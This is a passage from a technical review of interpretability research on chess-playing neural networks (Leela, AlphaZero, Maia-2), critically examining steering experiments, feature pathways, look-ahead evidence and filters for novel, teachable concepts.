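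The network's share of puzzles solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4% on a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues chose the strength on one half of the puzzles, tested it on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits. With the setting that worked best on the whole set, the network solved 519 puzzles it had failed before and failed 129 it had solved. On the separate set of forgotten puzzles, it recovered 71.7%.

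They also tried 50 random directions of the same length, choosing the strengths in the same way, and most of the safety-related directions did substantially better than the random ones. The search allowed both positive and negative strengths, and for all four safety-related terms the network solved more puzzles when it put less weight on safety, as the hypothesis predicts.

Steering might recover the forgotten puzzles simply by making the network prefer checks and captures, whatever their effect on safety. Comparing it with random directions can't rule this out. In these puzzles, 76.9% of the solutions give check and 77.9% are captures. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, so it does more than restore solutions that the last layer had dropped. A general preference for forcing moves could explain this too. One test would be to build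 a direction that only makes checks and captures more likely and see how many puzzles it recovers. Another would be to steer on puzzles with a quiet solution, where a preference for forcing moves should make the network perform worse.

Sandmann and colleagues built the directions by working backwards from the network's output to find a change that would shift its preferences. A direction found this way is almost certain to affect moves, but it might not be how the network represents "threats by the opponent". The experiment is therefore better evidence about why the network drops certain solutions than about how it stores a concept.

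### Controls for a steering experiment

The three experiments differ a great deal in what they rule out:

| Control | AlphaZero | Maia-2 | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random comparison | None described | Random features | 50 random directions |
| Same size of change | No comparison described | Same factors, but many features may be off | Same length and range of strengths |
| Held-out positions | Not stated | Yes | Yes |
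| Specific to the concept | Not tested across themes | Tested only for the retrained layers | Other Stockfish terms helped, but less consistently |

A random direction is the minimum control, and it is quite easy to beat. In a large layer, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction that the next layer uses, so it has little effect along that direction. It is also spread over all the neurons, while Schut and colleagues' vectors are concentrated in a few. A more demanding control would run their optimisation again with "better" and "worse" swapped at random within each pair of lines. If a solution exists, it would be a sparse vector made from real activations but with no chess idea behind it. If this vector improved play as much as the original, the concept would not explain the improvement.

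When researchers compare a concept vector with another vector, they should match the size of their effects on the network as well as their lengths. Two vectors of equal length can have very different effects if one mostly changes neurons that later layers ignore. Researchers can measure how much each intervention changes the whole list of move probabilities, then check whether the concept vector changes the moves related to the concept by more. They should also report results at a range of strengths, since a result that appears at only one strength may come from searching for a good setting.

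Held-out positions can't be ones that were used to find the vector or to choose the strength or layer. In chess, it also makes sense to keep positions from the same game in the same half of the data. Two positions a move apart share most of their pieces, so separating them would make the test much easier than it looks.

To test whether a vector is specific to one concept, researchers need to score it separately on puzzles for different concepts, because an overall score can't show where the gains came from. With vectors for knight outposts and open files, for example, they can apply each vector to both sets of puzzles. If the outpost vector helps the network solve 6 more outpost puzzles and 5 more open-file puzzles, it probably improves play in general or corrects some fault that affects both themes. If the gains are 6 and 0, the case that the vector represents an outpost concept is much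 stronger.

A newly discovered concept has no independent collection of puzzles with known solutions. Ablation doesn't need one, because researchers can compare the result with the move AlphaZero normally chooses. They could take prototypes that they didn't use to find the vector, remove the vector from the activations, and count how often the policy's move changes. They would then repeat the test on the same prototypes with the vectors of other concepts, matched for size. If the move changed much more often when they removed the concept that the prototypes are supposed to show, that would be evidence that the vector plays a role in those moves, even if nobody could say what it meant.

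## Tracing how features combine into a move in Leela

Steering can show that one concept affects Leela's choice, but not how thousands of features in 15 layers combine to produce a move. Lin and colleagues try to reconstruct this process for a given move as a graph, which they call a reasoning pathway. Its nodes are transcoder and Lorsa features, with arrows from each feature to the features it affects in later layers.

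### Building a pathway

With 30 sparse models and 30 active features per square in each, a position has up to 57,600 active features, if the same feature on two squares counts twice. To find the ones that matter for a move, Lin and colleagues change one at a time:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}} = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\, a\,\mathbf{w}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the residual stream at the feature's layer, $a$ is the feature's strength and $\mathbf{w}$ is the direction it writes. Setting $\alpha = -1$ ablates the feature, and $\alpha = -2$ reverses its contribution. Both interventions change Leela's own activations, so anything the sparse models fail to capture stays in the network. It can still influence the move, but it can't appear in the graph.

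The effect of a feature $f$ on a move $m$ is the change in the move's probability:

$$\mathrm{Eff}(f, m; \alpha) = P_{\text{steered}}(m) - P(m)$$

The effect of a feature $f_i$ on a later feature $f_j$ is the relative change in the later feature's strength:

$$\mathrm{Eff}(f_i, f_j; \alpha) = \frac{a_j^{\text{steered}} - a_j}{a_j}$$

Suppose removing a feature lowers a move's probability from 0.30 to 0.24 and a later feature's strength from 2.0 to 1.2. The effect on the move is the change in probability, −0.06. The effect on the later feature is the change in strength divided by the original strength, −0.8/2.0 = −0.4.

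In their case study, Lin and colleagues keep the 200 features with the largest influence on the move. They remove each in turn, measure how much the later features change, and draw arrows only to those that change by more than 10%. To make the graph readable, they group features with related meanings into single nodes.

They also checked that removing a feature is a fair way to measure its effect. They varied $\alpha$ from −2 to 2 for ten random features in each of 100 positions. The probability of the top move changed almost linearly with $\alpha$, with an average absolute correlation of 0.96. But the check varied only one feature at a time, so the method could still discard two features that each compensate when the other is removed.

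### A mate in one with a probability of 28.8%

In the main case study, White can give mate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. The white bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from recapturing. BT4 nevertheless gives the pawn capture fxg7+ the highest probability, 35.8%, followed by the mate Qxh7 at 28.8% and the queen move Qxd7 at 26.1%. Such failures are rare, since BT4 solves nearly all mate-in-one puzzles.

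Lin and colleagues tested several features in the pathway:

| Change | Probability of Qxh7 |
|---|---|
| None | 28.75% |
| Mask attention from d3 to h7 in three bishop features | 23.35% |
| Steer against the three bishop features with α = −2 | 0.7% |
| Copy "covered by the opponent's rook" from g7 to h7 | 9.32% |
| Remove the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |
| Take the g2 pawn off the board | 91.7% |

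The three bishop features are Lorsa features in layers 1, 7 and 8. They carry information from a bishop's square to the squares it controls. Masking zeroes their attention from d3 to h7, so they no longer pass on the information that the bishop controls h7. The mate becomes less likely, as expected from the label, but only by 5.4 percentage points. Lin and colleagues explain that the network spreads this information over several layers, so enough of it survives the masking. As evidence, they show that the three features write in similar directions, with cosines from 0.82 to 0.97, compared with 0.17 for a random baseline.

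The fall to 0.7% under stronger steering is harder to interpret. A proportional effect would double the 5.4-point drop and leave the mate at about 18%. Redundancy could explain the much larger drop, because subtracting more along one feature's direction also cancels the contributions of similar features. But steering this strong might also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the bishop, and there is no matched control. The masking result is smaller but more convincing, because masking changes only the link that the label describes.

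The rook feature is active on g7, where the rook protects the knight, and inactive on h7. Copying its strength to h7 should make the network compute as if the rook protected the pawn too. After the copy, several later features changed accordingly. Three features in layer 1 fell to zero, including one for a knight that blocks a rook's protection and one for queen checks supported along a diagonal. In layer 13, the feature for squares where a queen or rook could give mate fell by 31.5%.

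This is good evidence that the feature can influence how the network assesses the capture, but weaker evidence that the network normally relies on the feature's absence from h7 to tell that the pawn is undefended. In the catalogue, the feature has a recall of only 23.8%, so it is usually inactive even on squares that fit its rule. The rule also mentions a knight, which looked like a misprint, but the feature may respond specifically to knights protected by a rook, such as the one on g7. Copying it to a pawn's square would then create a combination that never occurs in a game. Rearranging the pieces so that the rook actually protects h7 would test whether the same later features change.

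The g2 experiment includes a check of this kind. Removing the pawn feature has nearly the same effect as removing the pawn itself, and this holds for the other candidate moves too:

| Move | Original | Without the feature | Without the pawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7 | 28.8% | 90.6% | 91.7% |
| fxg7+ | 35.8% | 1.20% | 0.26% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.28% | 0.61% |

The match makes it very likely that the feature signals a pawn on g2 to later layers. Leela's input already includes the pawn's position, so the discovery is how much an apparently irrelevant pawn affects the choice of move.

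### Whether Leela overvalues defence

Lin and colleagues conclude that Leela gives too much weight to defence in this position, and they call this "defensive fixation". In their account, the pawn makes White's queen and king look secure, so the network rates a cautious continuation above the mate. Their evidence is two links in the pathway, one for the queen and one for the king.

The pawn on g2 protects the queen on h3. Removing the pawn feature weakens a queen-exchange feature on h3 by 37%, and that feature tends to be stronger when the queen is protected. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that the network now treats the queen as unprotected and favors moving it. When they steered directly against the queen-exchange feature, with $\alpha = -2$, Qxh7 gained 3.62% and Qxd7 gained 2.03%. Even if these are percentage points, the gain for Qxh7, the mating move, is small next to the 61.8-point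 rise they are trying to explain. The gain for Qxd7 is also in the wrong direction, since removing the pawn feature nearly eliminates that move.

The link involving the king is a feature for possible checks by an enemy rook or queen. Without the pawn feature, this feature disappears from g2 and appears on g7, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a new danger there. Copying its strength from g2 to g7 on the original board lowered the probability of fxg7+ from 35.78% to 32.58%. Removing the pawn feature lowered it by 34.6 points, more than ten times as much. The two links may have a larger effect together, but the published experiments don't explain most of the change.

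Before conversion to probabilities, the score for Qxh7 rises from 2.04 to 3.53 when the pawn feature is removed, while fxg7+ falls from 2.26 to −0.79 and Qxd7 from 1.95 to −2.24. The alternatives lose more than the mate gains. These drops may be reasonable, because without the pawn White's queen loses a defender and the king loses some shelter. Another interpretation is therefore that Leela may score the mate too low to choose it unless the alternatives score badly. This would explain the numbers without any general tendency to overvalue defence.

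Broader evidence comes from Sandmann and colleagues, who found a shift towards safe moves in the late layers of an older Leela network. Their results on "forgotten" puzzles, which an earlier layer solves but the full network doesn't, are more relevant to the missed mate. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6% of these puzzles. In 97.0% of all the forgotten puzzles, the network's value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the move it chose. The change seems to happen very late, since 63.4% of the puzzles are still solved after the last attention layer, when only the last MLP remains.

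Sandmann and colleagues also ruled out that Leela's training rewards the wrong move. They ran the search that produces its training targets, and on average it put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. They suggest that the network has learned a preference for safe play that is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. As with their steering results, a preference against checks and captures could look much the same as a preference for safe play. Researchers could connect the two studies by checking whether Qxh7 ranks first in some earlier layer of BT4.

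For now, the claim about BT4 rests on one position that Lin and colleagues chose. They publish four other pathways, including one in which a knight moves to stop a mate on h7 and one in which a queen check also removes a threat of mate. But they don't report similar interventions for these cases, and Leela doesn't miss a mate in any of them.

### How much two moves have in common

To compare pathways over many positions, Lin and colleagues took Leela's top two moves and listed the 100 most influential features for each. If $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the two lists, their overlap is

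$$O(V_1, V_2) = \frac{|V_1 \cap V_2|}{|V_1 \cup V_2|}$$

The denominator counts every feature that is on at least one list, so the percentage is lower than the share of each list that the moves have in common. Two lists with 13 features in common contain 187 different features altogether, which gives an overlap of 7.0%. The last column below makes this conversion:

| Positions | Average overlap | Approximate number shared out of 100 |
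|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| Confident (probabilities at least 0.8 apart) | 1.63% | 3 |
| Confused (at most 0.2 apart) | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start on the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Random features | 0.17% | Less than 1 |

Lin and colleagues take the low overlap as a sign that Leela evaluates different moves in parallel, with largely separate features. That is plausible, but two aspects of the measurement could also produce a low overlap.

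Probabilities must add up to 1, so if two moves share all the probability, removing a feature that supports one of them might lower its probability by 5 points and raise the other's by 5. The two moves' lists of features then can't overlap if they contain only features that support a move, and must be identical if they contain the features with the largest effects in either direction. The low overlap figures suggest that the lists contain mostly supporting features. This might also explain why overlap is lower when the network is confident, since the other moves then have little probability that a feature could shift to both of the top two. Measuring effects on each move's score before it is converted to a probability would avoid the problem.

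The lists also seem to treat the same feature on different squares as different features. If so, a "queen can capture here" feature on h7 and the same feature on d7 would count as no overlap, even though the network uses one idea for both moves. The higher overlap for moves that start on the same square fits this explanation. A second count that ignores the square would show how much of the separation comes only from location.

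Lin and colleagues use two more measures to find out whether the pathways affect each other. Cohesion is the average effect of earlier features on later ones within a pathway:

$$C_{\text{oh}}(V) = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \mathrm{Eff}(f_i, f_j; -1)$$

where $E$ is the set of pairs in which $f_i$ comes before $f_j$. Coupling is the same average for pairs with one feature from each move's pathway. Cohesion was higher than coupling in every group of positions. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling only 1.8%.

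A cohesion of 67.1% is very high. It means that removing one feature typically changes a later one by about two thirds. Part of the reason may be that the sparse models keep only the 30 strongest features on each square. If a feature slips from 30th place to 31st, its recorded strength drops to zero, so a small change counts as 100%. Features in the same pathway are also likely to be on the same squares, where they can affect each other without attention. Comparing pairs of features that are equally far apart on the board would show whether belonging to the same pathway has an effect beyond that of distance.

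### Why influence gathers on two squares

In the deeper layers, the influential features are increasingly on the square where the move starts and the square where it ends. If $W_p$ is the total size of the effects of features on square $p$, the share on those two squares is

$$\frac{W_{\text{start}} + W_{\text{end}}}{\sum_p W_p}$$

In 1,000 random positions, this share rose with depth and came close to 1 in the last layer.

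Leela's policy head, the part that turns the final activations into moves, could produce this result by itself. Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, describe the transformer design that the Leela developers use. The head computes one vector $\mathbf{q}_i$ for each square as a starting point and another vector $\mathbf{k}_j$ for each square as a destination. Leaving aside promotions, the score of a move from $i$ to $j$ is

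$$\ell_{i\to j} = \frac{\mathbf{q}_i\cdot\mathbf{k}_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors. For Qxh7, the head uses only the final activations on h3 and h7. Everything relevant on the other 62 squares, such as the bishop on d3, must reach one of these two squares through attention before the network ends.

A feature on d3 in the last layer can't reach h7, because no attention layers remain. It therefore can't change the score of Qxh7, and can affect the move's probability only by changing the scores of other moves. This means the share must be high at the end, even in an untrained network with the same head. How early the rise begins is more informative, and an untrained network would be a useful baseline for it.

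### Look-ahead by patching and by pathway

The best-known evidence that Leela's network looks ahead without a search started from the same property of the policy head. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues guessed that if the network scores the current move from its start and end squares, it might store future moves on their squares too. They studied the older network that Sandmann and colleagues later used.

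They needed positions that are hard to solve by rules of thumb. From 900,000 Lichess puzzles, they kept those where Leela gives each of the player's correct moves a probability of at least 50% but a much smaller network gives none of them more than 10%. They also required the opponent's reply to be fairly obvious, so that there was one clear line to look for. This left 22,500 puzzles.

For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose changes that made Leela rate the correct move much lower but hardly affected the small network's output, because such a change probably matters for a reason that takes some calculation to find. They then applied activation patching, which Haoxing Du had used for ladders in Go, to one square and one layer at a time.

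Jenner and colleagues patched the square where the player's second move would land, after the opponent's reply. Doing so in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the altered square and the landing square of the player's first move. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. So the network's choice of its current move depends heavily on information stored at the square where its next move would land.

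Two further experiments support this. A probe could identify the player's move after the current one with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the network had random weights. Jenner and colleagues also blocked attention from the square where a piece lands on that later move, but only in heads that follow that piece's movement. This lowered the log odds of the current move by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles where the line continued further. Blocking it in heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network seems to compute what the piece would do on its new square.

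The result applies to a selected set of puzzles. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the player's first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17%. Jenner and colleagues also followed only the correct line, so they couldn't tell whether the network compares several lines.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined that question using 609 puzzles in which Leela is split about evenly between two moves. Patching the square of a later move in one line often raised the odds of the first move in the other. An attention head that carries information back from later moves also appeared to work separately for each line. These results support the idea of parallel pathways more directly than the overlap figures do, but they don't show that the network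 weighs the lines against each other, because weakening one move automatically raises the probability of the rest. Cruz also found traces of the player's third and fourth moves, which were weaker for more distant moves, but could not determine whether they reflect real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

Patching shows only which square contains important information, and the pathways can show what that information is. Jenner and colleagues illustrate their method with a puzzle in which White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a rook gives mate on h4. Lin and colleagues traced BT4's choice in what appears to be the same puzzle. Their graph includes features for the black pawn's control of g6, a group of features for a rook attack on h4, and a Lorsa feature in the last layer that carries information about the attack back to g6. This account is much more detailed, but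 it covers one puzzle and depends on the labels being right, whereas the patching result is an average over 22,500 puzzles.

Pathways are also better suited to finding unfamiliar concepts because tracing one requires only the move, whereas Jenner and colleagues had to know the correct line to decide which squares to compare. A feature is included in a pathway because of its effect, whether or not anyone can name it. An unnamed feature that appears in many pathways would be a better candidate for study than one chosen for its tidy examples. Lin and colleagues don't say how many of the 200 features behind Qxh7 they could label, so it is unclear how much of this pathway consists of ideas chess players already have.

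## Filtering concepts for novelty and teachability

A direction that changes a network's move may still represent something every club player knows, or a quirk of one position. Schut and colleagues have many vectors to filter, because they can get one from almost any position by comparing lines in AlphaZero's search tree. Grandmasters can't study thousands of vectors, so the researchers test whether a weaker network can learn from a vector's examples (teachability) and whether the vector fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones (novelty). About 17 of every 1,000 candidates pass both filters.

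### A unit of knowledge

Both filters start from a definition of a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that the concept helps with some task. In Schut and colleagues' example, a person who understands what a beak is can use that idea to identify beaks on birds. "Unit" means that the concept is minimal and contains nothing irrelevant.

In practice, keeping the vector sparse is meant to make the concept minimal, and teaching the concept to another player tests whether it is useful. Sparsity only roughly measures minimality, because a vector with few neurons can still mix two ideas, and an idea that the network spreads over many neurons would look far from minimal. The transfer test is closer to the definition. A student who plays unfamiliar positions better after the lesson has learned something, though perhaps not the intended concept.

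A concept need not be new to meet this definition, so a familiar unit of knowledge like the bishop pair qualifies. Schut and colleagues also require novelty because they want to find knowledge that is encoded in machines but that people don't have. Their guiding example is move 37 in the second game between Lee Sedol and AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

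### Positions where two versions disagree

Schut and colleagues start looking for novelty before they have any vectors to filter. They pick positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagree, hoping to find complex ideas that it learned late. In the appendix to their preprint, they report finding 3,974 such positions in 1,308 games, or about three per game.

A gap of 75 points is fairly small. By the standard Elo formula, the stronger version has an expected score of

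$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-75/400}} \approx 0.61$$

per game. (A footnote in the preprint gives 0.68, which would need a gap of about 131 points.) In some of these positions, the weaker version's move may be just as good or even better. Schut and colleagues later drop pairs of lines with similar values, which should remove many of the near ties.

This selection misses any idea that AlphaZero found early but people never did, because both versions would already know it. It also lets through ideas that AlphaZero learned late but people already know. For example, a network could take a long time to master a standard textbook endgame technique. Schut and colleagues also use a novelty score because they accept that learning a concept late doesn't make it new to people.

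### Teaching an earlier AlphaZero

For the teachability test, Schut and colleagues randomly split a vector's prototypes into a training set and a test set. Prototypes are further positions whose chosen lines fit the vector. The student is a checkpoint, a copy of AlphaZero saved partway through its training, because a small set of positions can't teach an untrained network the whole game.

The student should understand chess without knowing the concept. To estimate what it knows, the researchers count how often its favourite move matches the teacher's on the test positions:

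$$\mathrm{overlap}(\pi_s, \pi_t) = \frac{1}{|X_{\text{test}}|}\sum_{x \in X_{\text{test}}} \mathbf{1}\big[\arg\max \pi_s(x) = \arg\max \pi_t(x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_s$ and $\pi_t$ are the policies of the student and the teacher, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the two policies agree on 9 of 50 positions, the overlap is 0.18. Schut and colleagues use the latest checkpoint with an overlap below 0.2.

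The student then trains on the other prototypes to reduce

$$\sum_{x \in X_{\text{train}}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_t(x), \pi_s(x)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi_t, \pi_s) = \sum_m \pi_t(m)\log\frac{\pi_t(m)}{\pi_s(m)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two policies give every move $m$ the same probability, and it grows as they differ. Suppose the teacher gives three moves probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is about 0.63. If training shifts the student to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the divergence falls to about 0.10, and both networks now give the first move the highest probability. After training, the researchers measure the overlap on the test positions again.

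The teacher in these formulas is AlphaZero's policy without its search, but the vector comes from a choice made by the search. If the policy and the search select different moves in a prototype, the student learns the policy's move, which may not be the one the concept is supposed to explain.

In their published example, Schut and colleagues used the checkpoint from 16,000 training iterations as the student. After 50 epochs (passes through the prototypes), it played the test positions as well as checkpoints that had trained for another 10,000 to 250,000 iterations of self-play, depending on the concept. This is much less training, but each comparison covers only one concept's positions, while self-play has to improve every part of the game at once without a stronger player's answers to copy. The preprint's appendix lists 5 epochs per student, so the filter may have used much less training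 than the plotted curves.

### Random positions as a control

Almost any lesson from a much stronger player should help a weak student. As a control, Schut and colleagues therefore trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, again with AlphaZero's policy as the teacher. They chose AlphaZero's games over human ones because the games are of higher quality and the positions are closer to the network's usual inputs. They tested both kinds of student on the concept's prototypes and on random positions.

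Students taught with the prototypes improved faster on the concept than students taught with random positions, as expected if the prototypes share a useful idea. But the prototype-taught students also improved more on the random positions. If the lesson were specific to one concept, students taught with random positions should have improved more on those. The prototypes may be clearer or more instructive examples of good chess, whatever the vector behind them represents.

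A second control in the preprint uses random vectors. It may be more informative, because the same procedure can select prototypes for a random vector. According to the journal version, teaching from a random vector would lead to no improvement. This is surprising if taken literally, since random positions did help somewhat.

Neither control compares one concept with another. Researchers could teach a student concept A and then test it on the prototypes of concepts B and C. If the student improved as much on B and C as on A, the vectors would be picking out positions that are useful for teaching but don't represent distinct concepts. Positions from the same game should also be kept together in either the training set or the test set.

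### Why 97.6% of the candidates failed

The teachability stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The journal version attributes this to the rule that the student must start below 0.2, so the figure isn't the share of vectors that a student couldn't learn from. The journal version doesn't state how much a student has to improve for a concept to pass.

In a position with 30 legal moves, an untrained network would match the teacher's move about 3% of the time, so every vector would have a checkpoint below 0.2 if the researchers went back far enough. The rule can therefore reject a vector only if there is some limit on how weak the student may be, presumably because the student has to understand chess. In that case, even a weak AlphaZero plays the prototypes of most rejected vectors correctly at least a fifth of the time. The 97.6% would then mostly measure how many candidates were too easy, and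 would be little evidence of whether they could be taught.

The low starting score also makes some improvement likely. Schut and colleagues choose the student by its score on the same test positions they later use to measure progress. A checkpoint's agreement with the final network probably rises and falls a little during training, so this method can pick a checkpoint at a low point. Further training of almost any kind might then raise its score.

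When so few candidates survive, even a low rate of lucky passes matters. If 1% of worthless vectors passed by chance, they would make up about 10 of the 24 survivors. Retesting the survivors with new prototypes and a different checkpoint as the student would show how many are reliable.

### Rebuilding a vector from two sets of games

Chess players could in principle judge whether a concept is new, but Schut and colleagues see several problems with asking them. A complex idea is nearly always related to something familiar, such as a sacrifice or a long-term weakness, but it may still be new in how it applies to a certain arrangement of pieces. Any description will make the idea sound familiar, because the words already refer to existing ideas. The method also produces only a vector and some positions, without a description.

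They measure something more objective instead: whether a concept's vector fits the activations from AlphaZero's games better than those from grandmasters' games. They run 17,184 positions from each source through AlphaZero and stack the activations at one layer into two matrices. A singular value decomposition then gives each matrix a list of perpendicular directions, in order of how much of the activations they account for. The novelty score of a vector $\mathbf{v}$ is

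$$\min_{\boldsymbol\beta}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i \mathbf{u}_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2 \;-\; \min_{\boldsymbol\gamma}\Big\lVert \mathbf{v} - \sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i \mathbf{u}_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{u}_i^h$ are the directions from human games, $\mathbf{u}_i^a$ are those from AlphaZero's games, and $k$ is how many of them the reconstruction may use. Each term is the squared error of the best reconstruction.

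Suppose $\mathbf{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $k = 1$, the first human direction is (1, 0), and AlphaZero's first direction is (0, 1). The best reconstruction from the human direction is (0.6, 0), with an error of 0.8² = 0.64. The best from AlphaZero's direction is (0, 0.8), with an error of 0.6² = 0.36. The score is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the vector fits AlphaZero's games better. It is only partly novel, because the human direction still accounts for 36% of its squared length.

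Both reconstructions use the same $k$ because extra directions can only reduce the error. If AlphaZero had both (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the example, its error would be zero and the score would rise to 0.64 just because it had more directions. To pass, a vector must have a smaller error with AlphaZero's directions at every $k$ the researchers try. There is no minimum margin, so a vector that scores 0.001 at every $k$ passes, just as one that scores 0.28 does.

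The published notation appears to give the wrong directions. Schut and colleagues arrange each matrix with one row per position and one column per neuron, write the decomposition as $Z = U\Sigma V^\top$, and take the directions from the columns of $U$. Those columns have 17,184 entries, one per position, but a concept vector at layer 19 has 16,384, one per neuron, so only the columns of $V$ have the right length. This is probably a slip in the notation, because the calculation wouldn't run as written.

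The novelty filter removed 27.1% of the vectors that had passed the teachability test, leaving about 17 of the 24. It is much weaker than the teachability filter, perhaps because the optimisation builds each vector from AlphaZero's activations on positions in AlphaZero's games. The vector should therefore fit those games slightly better than human games, even if the idea is familiar. Researchers could calibrate the novelty score by applying it to vectors for known concepts, such as the bishop pair, and to vectors derived in the same way from positions in human games. If about 70% of these vectors also passed, the filter would not be detecting novelty.

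### What the rank comparison shows

Schut and colleagues also compare the ranks of the two matrices of activations, both to argue that AlphaZero has unfamiliar concepts and to decide which layers to search. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions needed to describe every activation in it, and they treat it informally as a proxy for the number of concepts.

| | Input | Layer 19 | Layer 20 | Layer 21 | Layer 23 |
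|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human games | 730 | 7,857 | 64 | 86 | 6,544 |
| AlphaZero's games | 728 | 8,269 | 64 | 88 | 6,771 |
| Maximum possible | 7,616 | 16,384 | 64 | 256 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games span 412 more directions than the human games at layer 19, a difference of 5.2%, and 227 more at layer 23, a difference of 3.5%. So at least 412 of the independent directions in AlphaZero's games at layer 19 lie outside the space that the human games span. But the human games could also have directions that AlphaZero's games lack, perhaps thousands of them. Their number can be computed from the rank of the two matrices stacked together, but not from the two separate ranks alone.

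Greater variety could also explain the difference. AlphaZero's games are longer, for instance, so they may contain more kinds of position without containing new ideas. Schut and colleagues reply that greater variety should also raise the rank of the input, but the input rank is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games.

The input rank is a poor test of variety, though, because it is almost at its limit in both sets. There are 12 × 64 = 768 combinations of a piece and a square, but 32 never occur because a pawn can't stand on the first or last row. That leaves 736, plus a few entries for things like castling rights. AlphaZero's full input also includes earlier positions, but with ranks this low they can have added almost nothing. Nearly any large collection of games would come close to this limit, so two collections could both have ranks of about 730 even if their openings, pawn structures and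 endgames were very different.

Rank also doesn't measure how common or how strong a direction is. A neuron that is active in a single position can add 1 to the rank, the same as a pattern that appears in half the games. Schut and colleagues used more positions than a layer has neurons so that the sample size would not cap the rank. The rank may still be growing at that sample size, so another 17,000 positions from each source could raise both ranks and change the gap between them. Comparing two separate samples of human games would show how large a difference arises by chance.

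### Games are not the same as knowledge

Both sets of positions pass through AlphaZero's network, so the "human" matrix contains AlphaZero's representations of positions from grandmaster games and doesn't show how the grandmasters understood them. The novelty score therefore compares two collections of games, and a concept can be missing from the human games even if grandmasters know it.

A concept can be rare in human games even though strong players know it. Grandmasters usually resign when they are clearly lost, so their games seldom show the end of a conversion that every strong player knows how to carry out. If AlphaZero's games continue further, a vector for that technique could count as novel. A well-known trap may also be rare because opponents know how to avoid it. Conversely, an unfamiliar idea could count as known because a player may stumble into a position that illustrates it,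 and the position would be in the human set even if the player didn't understand the idea and chose the wrong plan.

The network may also distinguish more finely between positions like those it trained on. This could raise the rank for AlphaZero's games even if both sets of games contain the same amount of chess knowledge. Running both sets through a network trained on human games, such as Maia, could test this. If AlphaZero's games still have the higher rank, they are probably more varied. If the difference disappears or reverses, the original result mostly reflects which games the first network trained on.

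The student is also a poor stand-in for a person, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge in the preprint that teaching an AI agent may differ from teaching people. The student is an earlier version of its teacher with the same architecture, so it probably already has many of the internal patterns that the lesson depends on. Training can also adjust millions of its weights slightly to fit the prototypes, whereas a person has to find an idea in a few examples and remember it. A network could therefore learn a concept that no person can. It could also fail to learn one from examples that a person might understand with a verbal hint.

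The student's level also matters. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero began to represent many ordinary human concepts clearly at around 32,000 training steps. If the two training runs are comparable, a student from 16,000 iterations hasn't learned much of what people know, so its progress could come from ideas that grandmasters already know. Schut and colleagues address both weaknesses by giving the surviving prototypes to grandmasters.

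### Relating a surviving concept to known ones

The filters don't describe the concepts that pass. To get some idea of what these concepts mean, Schut and colleagues fit a graph that links the discovered vectors to the vectors of labelled concepts. The weight of each link depends on how strongly the two concepts are related and how often they occur together.

One discovered concept has a positive link to White's space, a negative link from it, and positive links in both directions with recapturing. The researchers interpret the positive link to space as the plan's aim, and explain the negative link by saying that space is easier to gain when there is little to begin with. Both explanations make sense for chess, but opposite signs would have been almost as easy to explain.

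The graph suggests what "new" could mean here, since it links a concept to space and recapturing, which chess players already understand. Schut and colleagues believe that such concepts combine familiar ideas in unusual ways or apply them where people would not think to. That is a reasonable kind of novelty, but the score can't distinguish it from a familiar idea that is just more common in AlphaZero's games.

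### Later measures

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* provides the closest later measure. It scores a written explanation of a move by how well the motif described generalises to new positions. Current language models scored poorly when asked directly, because they often described superficial facts about the board. The paper's method, BinProp, has the same models look for properties that appear in one continuation but not the other. This raised every model's score and nearly tripled the average, without any training. The method also found useful concepts in Go, draughts and shogi without further tuning.

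Like the work on AlphaZero, BinProp compares two lines and requires the result to hold in other positions. But it looks for motifs that a language model can put into words, so it would probably miss an idea that has no name, and a high score doesn't mean that the motif is new. Researchers could combine the two approaches by giving BinProp half of the prototypes of a surviving AlphaZero vector and checking whether the motif it finds also fits the other half. If it does, the concept can be described, and chess players can judge from the description whether they already knew it.

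Lomasov and colleagues use sparse vectors much like those of Schut and colleagues, but to detect concepts that people have already named. The matches are weaker in the deeper layers of their chess transformer. Unfamiliar concepts may be in those layers, but the weaker matches don't establish that any particular direction is new.

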